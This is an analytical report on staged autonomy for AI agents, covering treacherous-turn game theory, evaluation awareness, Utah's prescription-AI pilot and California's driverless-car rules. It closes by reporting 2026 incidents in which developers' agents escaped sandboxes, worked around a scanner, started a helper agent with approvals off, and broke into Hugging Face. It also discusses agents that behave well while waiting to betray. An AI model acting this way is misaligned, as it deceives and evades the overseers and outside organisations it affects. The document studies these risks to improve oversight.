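Economists have studied a similar problem between business partners. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a relationship between a principal, such as a manager, and an agent, such as a new employee. In each period the principal decides how much to put at stake, and the agent then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the stakes. Betrayal ends the relationship, harms the principal and gives the agent a gain whose size only the agent knows in advance. A "bad" agent gains more from one betrayal than from cooperating forever, so it will eventually betray. The principal would like this to happen while the stakes are low.

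A simplified case shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent can betray once, gains nothing from cooperating before then, and values a gain in the next period at 90% of the same gain now (a **discount factor**, δ, of 0.9). The stakes are 1 in the first period, 2 in the second and 10 in the third.

| When it betrays | Stake | Value to the agent at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 2 | 2 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
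| Period 3 | 10 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 |

The agent cooperates twice and betrays at the largest stake, so its record is perfect until the day it matters. In general, it gains by waiting whenever the next stake, discounted, is larger than the present one:

δ × next stake > present stake.

If an untrustworthy agent discounts future gains by 10% per period, it will betray early only if each stake is at most 1/0.9 times the one before, a rise of about 11%. At that rate, raising a refund limit from $50 to $200 would take 14 steps, and raising it from $50 to $10,000 would take 51, but most ladders have only four or five levels. An operator could take larger steps by waiting longer between them. After ten periods at one level, for instance, the next stake could be almost 2.9 times as large, because the agent discounts it ten times.

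Hua and Watson's full model is harsher. A bad agent in it also profits from cooperating, which gives it another reason to wait. If it betrays now, it gets αₖx, where αₖ is the present stake and *x* is its gain from betrayal, measured in periods of cooperation at the same stake. If it cooperates once more and then betrays, it gets αₖ + δαₖ₊₁x. The two are equal when

αₖ₊₁/αₖ = (*x* − 1)/(δ*x*).

In one of Hua and Watson's numerical examples, δ is about 0.905 and *x* ranges from about 11.5 to 30 among bad agents. By this formula, every bad agent betrays immediately only if stakes rise by no more than about 0.9% per period. If stakes rise by more than about 6.8% per period, every bad agent waits. In one possible outcome they describe, no bad agent betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30. The agent has a 62% chance of being bad, so after 29 periods of perfect cooperation the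 principal faces a 62% chance of betrayal.

The theory still gives some of the best support for starting small. If the principal could choose only between no trust and full trust, and good agents were rare enough, it would never trust anyone. Small first stakes make cooperation with good agents possible however rare they are. People seem to understand this intuitively. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had pairs of players choose twice between cooperating and cheating. The hypothesis was that cooperation improves if the stakes are higher in the second round, though not too much higher. Hua and Watson report that players who could set the stakes themselves did start small.

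A slow schedule works only if the principal keeps to it. Hua and Watson also describe an outcome in which every bad agent betrays in the first period. A principal whose agent cooperates in that period knows the agent is good, so it has every reason to skip straight to full stakes. But if agents expect this, bad ones will cooperate in the first period too. Watson's earlier *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that good and bad partners separate quickly in the most efficient arrangements, while his work on partners who can renegotiate finds that they separate more slowly. The shop could undermine its own schedule if it published a cautious one and then skipped two levels after a good month. GitLab's practice of regularly asking why autonomy hasn't widened adds to the temptation to skip levels.

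Early exposure isn't always worthwhile either. In Hua and Watson's model, if a betrayal harms the principal more than it benefits any bad agent, the principal does best when bad agents betray immediately. If the harm is smaller than even the mildest bad agent's gain, the principal prefers them to cooperate for as long as possible and accepts the loss at the end. An operator might sensibly take this second approach with an agent that handles small refunds, but should not with one that controls the customer database.

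It is unclear what discount factor an AI agent would have, if any. Even an agent with no impatience would have a factor of 0.9 if there were a 10% chance that the shop would replace it before its next promotion, because a replaced agent never reaches the larger stake. Frequent replacement would therefore make waiting less attractive. But Bostrom points out that an AI may be indifferent to its own shutdown if it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine the failure, so that they trust the next system more. Such an agent has a discount factor close to 1, and no schedule of rising stakes would expose it.

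### Telling a test from real work

An operator could fake a high-stakes situation instead of waiting for a real one. The shop could give the agent what looks like a working password for the live database and see whether the agent uses it. This would be a good test if the agent believed the password was real.

Some models can now distinguish evaluation from real deployment and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This ability, often called evaluation awareness, makes a test a weaker guide to real use, whether or not the model is hiding something. A model with nothing to hide might still treat an obviously invented emergency as a puzzle, much as a person might press a button in a video game that they would never press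 at work.

Tests can provide much less evidence if the agent recognises them. Suppose an agent is given 200 fake opportunities to do harm and takes none of them. If it believed they were all real, the tests rule out a misconduct rate above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. If it recognised 90% of them as fake and would have behaved well in those whatever its aims, only the other 20 count, and the limit rises to about 14%, though the operator doesn't know which 20 they were.

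Supervised work involves real code and real customers, so the agent has no staged test to detect. But the agent can tell from the approval step that it is being supervised. The shop could hide that step by telling the agent that its merges go live immediately, while an engineer holds each one for review. If the agent's error rate stayed the same over several weeks, the shop would have some direct evidence, at little risk, of how the agent behaves when it thinks it is unsupervised. The agent might notice the delay, though, and the trial wouldn't show how it would behave with much more at stake.

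### The case that failures are mostly mistakes

Many people who run agents would find the treacherous turn remote from their problems. Most of the failures they see are mistakes and overreach, such as an agent misunderstanding a request, deleting the wrong folder, or taking a vague instruction as permission for something the user never intended. The 52 real cases that Anthropic used to test its automated review involved agents that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Agents do such things while people are supervising them, so attentive reviewers will find them in a supervised record. On this view, the shop should worry about task mix and missed errors, and treat the treacherous turn as a problem for much more powerful systems.

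This is a reasonable order of priorities for an agent that merges 20-line fixes, because the shop knows that mistakes happen and has no evidence that its agent is waiting for a chance to misbehave. But the list of observed failures can't show whether it is, because an agent that was successfully waiting would appear there only for its ordinary mistakes, if at all.

A promotion gate doesn't screen out an agent that behaves carefully while waiting for a bigger opportunity to misbehave. Suppose that out of 100 agents, 50 are careless, 49 are careful and honest, and one is careful but waiting. A perfect gate removes the 50 careless agents, so the waiting agent goes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. The gate has done a lot of good, since the other 49 promoted agents really are careful, but it gives no reason to think that the remaining risk has fallen.

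The two views differ on which permissions a clean record can justify. If failures are mostly mistakes, a long enough record can justify almost any permission whose errors the shop can tolerate. If an agent might be behaving well while it waits for a chance to do harm, some permissions need another justification however long the record is. The shop can apply the first view to library updates and the second to anything that would let an agent empty the bank account or switch off its own monitoring. This does little to limit agents' work, because they rarely need those permissions.

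### Evidence after promotion

The last premise, that people will notice and contain new mistakes, has strong support where the shop has caps and a quick rollback. A $50 refund limit works whether the agent is careless, confused or malicious. But the person approving each action used to notice most of the mistakes, and after promotion she no longer reviews each one.

Promotion removes the supervision that produced the agent's record, so an agent promoted on good evidence can keep its new level for years with almost no evidence about its later work. If an engineer checks all ten of the agent's merges each day at level 3 but none at level 4, a month without reported problems at level 4 could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that nobody looked. Alarms and customer complaints will reveal a broken checkout page but not a slightly wrong delivery charge.

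Sampling restores some of the checking the shop has lost. If the engineer reads a quarter of the merges, she checks 2.5 a day, and a further 149 checked cases take about 60 working days instead of 15. She should choose which merges to read at random, and only after the agent has made them, so that it can't predict her choice and behave well only on the merges she will read. The sample is therefore evidence about unsupervised work, which no number of approvals before promotion could provide.

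A small sample can be informative when an agent may be much worse than it seemed. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, gives an example with airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. The risk per flight on a new model is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the small chance that the model is bad. Flights without surprises, under strict monitoring, reduce that risk.

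The same reasoning works for the shop. Suppose its agent failed in 0.5% of supervised merges, and there is a 10% chance that it will fail in 20% of unsupervised ones. Before anyone reads an unsupervised merge, the expected failure rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45%.

If the engineer then reads 20 randomly chosen merges and finds nothing wrong, the chance that she has the bad version falls from 10% to about 0.14%, and the expected rate falls to about 0.53%. This takes eight working days if she reads a quarter of the merges. The calculation assumes that she catches every error and that a bad agent fails from the start, so it does nothing to rule out an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

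Sampling also finds problems only after they have happened. If she reads one merge in four, an agent that keeps making mistakes will have made four, on average, by the time she reads one. This is fine for typos and most library updates. But if a single merge does serious harm, there is a 75% chance she never reads it, and even if she does, the harm may already be done.

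## Staged permission set by regulators

Operators set most promotion gates for their own agents, but two American states have written gates into legal permissions. In Utah, an AI system that renews prescriptions gets less physician review as more patients use it. In California, a self-driving car may drive without a safety driver after its maker has tested with one for a set distance. Both schemes set numerical thresholds, and in both a public official decides whether the system advances to the next stage.

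### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic offers medical advice through a chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that Doctronic's software would become the first AI to legally renew prescriptions in the United States. Utah normally requires a licensed person to authorise a renewal. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend such a rule for one company, but only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. Here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

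A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and new illnesses. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, so its authority is narrow even when nobody checks its work.

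The phases are in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
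| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some press reports describe a different gate from the one in the signed agreement, which sets the first stage at 250 patients in total. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that relies on Politico, gives the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement lists drugs in at least nine classes, so the press version would be much harder to meet, requiring at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions.

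The version in the press, with a separate count for each drug class, would also be a better gate because it would at least guarantee a record of reviewed renewals for blood thinners. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients average only one or two per drug, and many of those patients are probably renewing common blood pressure or cholesterol pills. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding if someone misses an interaction with another drug. Under the agreement, the software could finish phase one without a physician having reviewed any renewals of either.

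Reaching 250 patients isn't meant to be enough by itself to start phase two. The agreement lists benchmarks for phase one, such as how often the software approves a request and how often the physician agrees, but sets no pass mark for any of them. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) added that the software must show "consistent safety" before phase two can begin, which it also didn't quantify. The 250-patient threshold therefore determines how long phase one lasts, and officials judge whether the results are good enough. Even if the software made no errors in 250 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

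### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the software declined to renew, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and considered it too cautious in the other 31%.

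Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and reports only percentages. To see what they would mean, suppose there were 250 cases:

| The software's decision | Cases | What physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 180 | Agreed with 164 and questioned 16 |
| Pass to a physician | 70 | Agreed with 48 and found 22 too cautious |

Physicians would have agreed with 212 of the 250 decisions, or about 85%. After the second review, about five recommended renewals would still have no physician's support. With 180 recommendations, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 95%, and a smaller sample would widen that range.

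The two kinds of disagreement have different consequences. If a renewal is wrongly held up, the patient has to wait for a physician, which is a nuisance and occasionally a danger if the medicine runs out. But a patient may keep taking a harmful drug for three months if a renewal wrongly goes through. Both kinds count equally in the 85% figure, so it would be a poor basis for promotion. The five unsupported renewals would be much more informative about the risk of phase two.

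The 97% figure counts a renewal as approved if either physician approved it, even if the other had doubts. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. If a second physician had also reviewed the other 164 and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the recommendations. The 97% is still useful, because a request for more information isn't a finding that the renewal was wrong, but it is close to the most favourable way of counting.

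The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair benchmark, because no system can agree with every doctor when doctors themselves disagree. But it doesn't establish whether the software is as safe as a doctor, because two physicians might disagree mostly about paperwork, while the software and a physician disagree about drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, states that the reported disagreements carried no risk, a minor risk or a minor-to-moderate one, and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident.

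Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. The company charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and saves money when its doctors no longer have to check each one, so it has a reason to want high agreement. But physicians who approved every renewal without reading would have produced 100% agreement, so the 9% disagreement is some evidence that they were reading. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which matters more for this pilot than another few hundred cases reviewed by the company's staff.

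### Why 91% and 99% measure different things

Before the pilot began, people often cited a higher figure. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) quotes a state spokesperson saying that the software's prescription recommendations had matched those of human doctors in more than 99% of cases. Compared with that figure, the 91% looks like a sharp drop once the software was used with real patients.

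The 99% figure comes from Doctronic's study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or chat, which the company summarised in its proposal to the state. In each visit, the software and a clinician both considered a patient with a new complaint. Their treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases, but their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. In at least 18% of visits, therefore, the plans aligned despite different leading diagnoses. That can be sensible, since a doctor may recommend rest and fluids for either of two viruses, but it is a loose standard of agreement.

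Renewing a prescription is a narrower decision about whether a patient should keep taking a drug at the same dose. The physician either approves the renewal or doesn't, and a different assessment of the patient's kidney function can change that decision. The 91% figure also excludes every case the software declined to renew, while the 99.2% figure covers all 500 visits. Because the two figures differ in the task, the standard and the cases they include, the gap between them isn't evidence that the software got worse.

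The 99.2% was also weak evidence for starting the pilot, because the study didn't test renewals. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study convinced Doctronic's founders and impressed the Department of Commerce. For the shop, this would be like letting a support agent issue refunds because it had answered product questions well. The state's first phase addressed the problem correctly by collecting a record of actual renewals while a physician still had to approve each one.

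### The dispute over phase two

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and interactions and make sure the drug still works. Without these checks, the board argued, patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

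The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to phases two and three, so it remains unanswered. The harm the board described would also barely appear in the pilot's record. If a patient stays on a drug that a doctor would have replaced, nothing happens on the day of the renewal, and Doctronic has to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of.

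Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a JAMA Health Forum article, points out that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a check-up. The agreement partly preserves this by limiting how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician. But an agreement rate will not detect a missed case of high blood pressure in someone who came only for allergy tablets.

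The same article criticised the lack of independent evaluation and Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability. Several of the critics' points led to changes. Besides the independent evaluation, the state's slides list updated terms on liability and the removal of a drug from the approved list, and the office has set up a working group with the licensing board. Because the scheme was public, outsiders could read the agreement and object before anyone reduced the supervision, which is an advantage over a private scheme.

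In phase one, a physician who spots a dangerous interaction can stop the prescription. In phase two, physicians review prescriptions after they are issued, so the patient may already have taken the pills. The physician can then only limit the harm, and a later review leaves less chance to do so. The state's letter requires the review "soon" after the prescription. Fierce Healthcare describes a looser second phase, in which the company checks 10% of cases. Under the signed agreement, physicians would review all 1,000 patients' renewals, but the office's director can amend the procedure in writing. If Fierce Healthcare is right, the pilot would lose nine-tenths of its evidence about renewals issued without prior review.

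In phase three, at least 90% of renewals go unread. Patients are then protected mostly by the system's narrow authority, including the 90-day limit, the list of approved drugs and the required visits to a clinician. Pharmacists provide a second check, since each renewal is labeled as coming from an AI system and they can send any of them to a physician. But they will probably question fewer renewals if the first few hundred are fine.

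### Changes and demotion

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found so many of its refusals too cautious. In the example with 250 cases, the aim would be to approve the 22 that physicians thought were safe, but the change may also let through some of the 48 that the system was right to hold back. The 91% agreement rate applies to the old setting, so it can't show how the system would behave under the new one. Regular software updates are expected under the agreement, but the count of patients doesn't restart after an update.

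The agreement has no rule that returns the software to an earlier phase. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason, require a plan to fix a problem, or add new safeguards, which could include bringing back review before release. Officials would have to decide to do so, because no error rate or injury triggers it automatically. This is tolerable for a single phase in which physicians check everything. Once renewals go out before review, a written trigger would save time, such as a rule that any serious injury restores full review that day.

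So far the state has narrowed the pilot by removing individual drugs, two of them according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). This is a sensible kind of demotion, since a problem with one drug is weak evidence about whether the software can renew another. The state has also received an outside security test, which found that people trying to manipulate the software might succeed. Officials concluded that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. That may be right, but the gate relies on a count of 250 ordinary patients and includes no adversarial test, so it can't confirm that harm is also unlikely when someone tries to manipulate the software.

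In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. By early November the state had approved three newer pilots. HealthDay and the law firm Holland & Knight both covered them, but neither reported that Doctronic had moved past phase one. The agreement was to last 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. If slow demand kept the pilot in phase one, the next 1,000 patients would take more than two years at the same pace, longer than any extension allows. An expiry date protects patients if officials forget about a pilot, but it also gives officials a reason to decide before they have enough evidence.

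### Utah's newer gates

Utah's next agreements are more exact. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams, including first prescriptions, which Doctronic's software may not write. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions and the app misses no "hard stops", cases where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and the app must call in a physician.

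A separate rule for hard stops is a clear improvement because, without it, an app could prescribe an unsuitable cream to three patients in 100 and still exceed 95%. AWS gives safety its own minimum for the same reason.

The "zero" rule is less strict than it sounds, because it tests the app only on patients who have a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 patients have one, an app that misses one hard stop in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. The agreement rate is also unreliable in a sample this small. An app with a true agreement rate of 91% would agree in at least 95 of 100 cases about 10% of the time. Nolla's developers could make the test harder by adding invented patients with known hard stops.

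Doctronic's 91% agreement with physicians would fall short of the 95% the state required of Nolla, though the two figures aren't quite comparable. A physician who asked Doctronic for more information counted as disagreeing, and Nolla's doctors, who review an acne cream, have fewer drug interactions to consider. The state has little reason to require the same figure of every pilot, but it does have reason to set each figure before seeing the results, as it did for Nolla.

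The licensing board also has a larger role this time. Nolla met its members before the state approved the pilot, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will also take part in the wider programme. Reviews need people to do them, however, and in its slides the state asks the board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

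### California's rules for self-driving vehicles

California's gate counts miles. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer has to go through three stages in order:

1. It tests the vehicle with a safety driver on board.
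2. It tests the vehicle without a driver.
3. It applies to use the vehicle commercially.

Each kind of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles such as freight trucks. According to the law firm Covington, a car therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before commercial use, and a truck needs at least a million, including 200,000 in California. Requiring ten times as many miles for trucks makes sense because they do more damage in a crash.

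A large company can cover the required 50,000 miles quickly. The fleet of 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined would take 20 hours, while a start-up with one car would need almost three months. The requirement therefore usefully keeps out beginners whose cars have barely been on the road, but it hardly slows a company that already has a fleet. It also doesn't require the miles to be free of crashes. Even if it did, it would rule out only cars that crash more than about 32 times as often as human drivers.

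The second stage, driverless testing, is the best part of the design because it produces evidence about the car on its own before the manufacturer can run a commercial service with it. The record from testing with a safety driver is less conclusive, since the driver may take over just before the car makes a mistake. Most ladders for AI agents skip this stage and go straight from approved actions to unsupervised use. Driverless testing doesn't protect pedestrians, though, because they face the same car whether or not it has a paying passenger.

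The manufacturer meets most of its burden of proof through the safety case, which must explain why its hardware, software and operations are safe, with evidence on at least 14 subjects. Under California's rules, the department evaluates this argument, may hire outside experts, and can refuse the permit based on the safety case. Federal regulators had already spent almost a decade encouraging companies to publish safety assessments, but these were voluntary, nobody approved them, and Covington describes them as mostly high-level narratives.

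To allow commercial use, the department must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death, but the rules don't define that term. As in Utah, the rules set a minimum amount of testing and an official judges the rest. A numerical limit on deaths would look strict but wouldn't help the official decide, because nobody can measure a death rate in 100,000 miles of driving.

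California is much stricter than Utah about changes. A manufacturer needs a modified permit for any of seven listed changes, from a different level of automation to different days of operation, and each modification brings new mileage and safety-case requirements. This matches the principle that evidence should cover the conditions in which the system will work. Covington warns manufacturers to allow time for these modifications. The rule may also lead a company to avoid a change that would make its cars safer, or to hold back several changes and make them together, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a problem.

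### How California demoted Cruise

California had already shown how demotion works under its earlier rules. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had permission to run a commercial driverless service in San Francisco. On 10 August 2023, a second state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, allowed it to charge for rides at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed.

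On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for commercial use and driverless testing, with immediate effect. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so it dropped two stages at once, to the lowest stage.

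The department had concluded that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said that the video Cruise showed them the day after the crash ended at the first stop, before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. Either way, 22 days passed between the crash and the suspension, and for much of that time officials didn't know about the dragging. A rule that demotes a system immediately can't work until regulators have the evidence, and here the evidence was held by the company that stood to lose its permit.

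No mileage requirement would have prevented the crash. By its own count, Cruise had driven more than 5 million miles without a driver, 100 times the distance California now requires for that stage. A person lying under a car that has just stopped is a rare situation, and the software responded with a manoeuvre that is usually safe. Someone working through a safety case might find this kind of hazard by asking what the car does after a collision if it can't tell where the person went, but it is unclear whether a reviewer would have asked that in 2022.

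The department also set no numerical threshold for lifting the suspension. It gave no end date and required Cruise to complete a list of steps to the department's satisfaction. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The case shows that a regulator can demote a large fleet quickly once it decides to. Because the case involves one company and one kind of failure, it can't show whether regulators usually notice problems in time.

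The 2026 rules give the department more choices between a warning and a suspension. It may now limit the size of a manufacturer's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. In August 2023 it had to ask for such limits. Manufacturers also have to report system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles as well as collisions. These events are far more common than deaths, so they can reveal a decline in safety after thousands of miles instead of millions. Police who see a car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, so some violations will come to light even if the company's own monitoring misses them.

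### How the two schemes compare

| | Utah's prescription pilots | California's vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate counts | Patients, and for Nolla also agreement and missed hard stops | Miles at each stage |
| Who produces the record | The company, with outside evaluation or oversight | The manufacturer, though police can issue it with notices of traffic violations |
| Who decides on promotion | The AI policy office, with the licensing division | The Department of Motor Vehicles |
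| What a change requires | Written approval if it alters the agreed procedure | A modified permit for seven kinds of change |
| What sends a system back | A decision by the state, with no fixed trigger for Doctronic | A finding of unreasonable risk or imminent hazard |

Utah's count of patients is a better measure than California's count of miles, because physicians can judge every renewal, at least in the early phases, while a mile on an empty road at night tests very little. California can't have an expert judge every turn and lane change, so it needs the safety case to cover what the miles don't test. The shop's coding agent is closer to Utah's software, since an engineer can read each merge, while an agent that takes thousands of small steps a day has more in common with California's vehicles.

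Neither state has published a comparison between systems that went through its gate and systems that didn't. Utah's results so far come from the phase in which physicians check everything, so they are evidence that the software and the physicians usually agree. They can't yet show what happens to patients when physicians check later or not at all.

### What general AI rules require

Rules that cover many kinds of AI require human oversight but leave others to set the thresholds. The main legal example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output, and stop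 it.

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. That is close to the idea behind an autonomy ladder, but the article has no levels and doesn't specify what record would justify less oversight or what event should bring more. A company could comply by having a person approve every decision, or perhaps by giving that person a monitoring screen and a stop button. The article's only numerical rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. However accurate the system has been, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

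These duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force that month and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The shop's coding agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it even then.

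Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January, is voluntary but much more specific about agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, and to choose checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. Examples of these checkpoints include irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. The framework also warns that people may come to trust an agent too readily, and recommends checking whether their oversight still works.

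The framework recommends a gradual rollout, for instance starting with trained users, safer tools and less important systems. An organisation that followed it would have most of the parts of graduated autonomy, but would still have to decide how many cases to require at each stage, how many errors to allow, and what should return the agent to an earlier stage.

General rules have good reason not to set a single threshold for agent autonomy. One threshold for hiring software, refund agents and acne prescriptions would be too strict for some and useless for others, and Utah needed separate negotiations to choose its thresholds for one drug app. Currently, though, a company could give an agent full autonomy after ten cases without an error and cite a stop button as its human oversight. A general rule could require each operator to write down its own threshold before the trial starts and to tell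 a regulator about any change.

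## When developers' own agents exceeded their permissions

OpenAI and Anthropic test and use their newest agents before customers get them, and they set the limits on what the agents may do. In 2026 some of these agents exceeded those limits, and the companies took away access, paused training and, in one case, cancelled a release. These incidents are the best public evidence so far on whether limits hold for very capable agents, though most of the details come from the companies themselves.

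### An agent that lost its access and got it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the clearest case of demotion, which involved an OpenAI model built to work alone on one problem for hours or days. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and some OpenAI staff had limited, monitored access to it.

In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask for a pull request on a public GitHub page, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox should have blocked this, but after an hour the model found a way out and opened the pull request.

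OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite the method, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

Earlier models had run into the same restriction and given up. The sandbox's record was therefore clean partly because those models hadn't tried very hard to get around the restriction, and it didn't show whether the sandbox could contain a more persistent model.

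In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran the evaluation. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, it deliberately worked around the scanner. It openly described this in both its messages to the user and its reasoning. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome would not be.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made several changes before restoring it:

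- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models tended to lose track of them in long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

Forgetting may explain some of the overreach, but it can't explain the scanner incident, where the model knew what it was getting around.

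To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

This is close to the re-promotion that Weber and Taneja propose, in which a demoted agent has to qualify again. The evidence was thin, though, because OpenAI published neither a catch rate nor the number of sessions, and it tested the safeguards on the kinds of incident that had prompted them. Such a test is reasonable evidence that similar incidents won't recur, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen.

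The misses are also more worrying than "low severity" suggests. In one, the model started a second coding agent with its approval prompts turned off, although the job didn't require that. In another, it explored other running machines without a good reason and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out, so it did no harm. The damage was small each time, but giving a helper agent more freedom than the work needs is a habit that a promotion gate is supposed to detect.

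### Break-ins at other organisations

On the day OpenAI published that account, it also found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to stay inside a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, they escaped, compromised outside accounts and got into Hugging Face's systems.

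The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

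OpenAI responded by withdrawing permissions from both its agents and its own researchers. It paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the stricter safeguards to the intrusion and to early evidence that the company's next model might be dangerously good at hacking.

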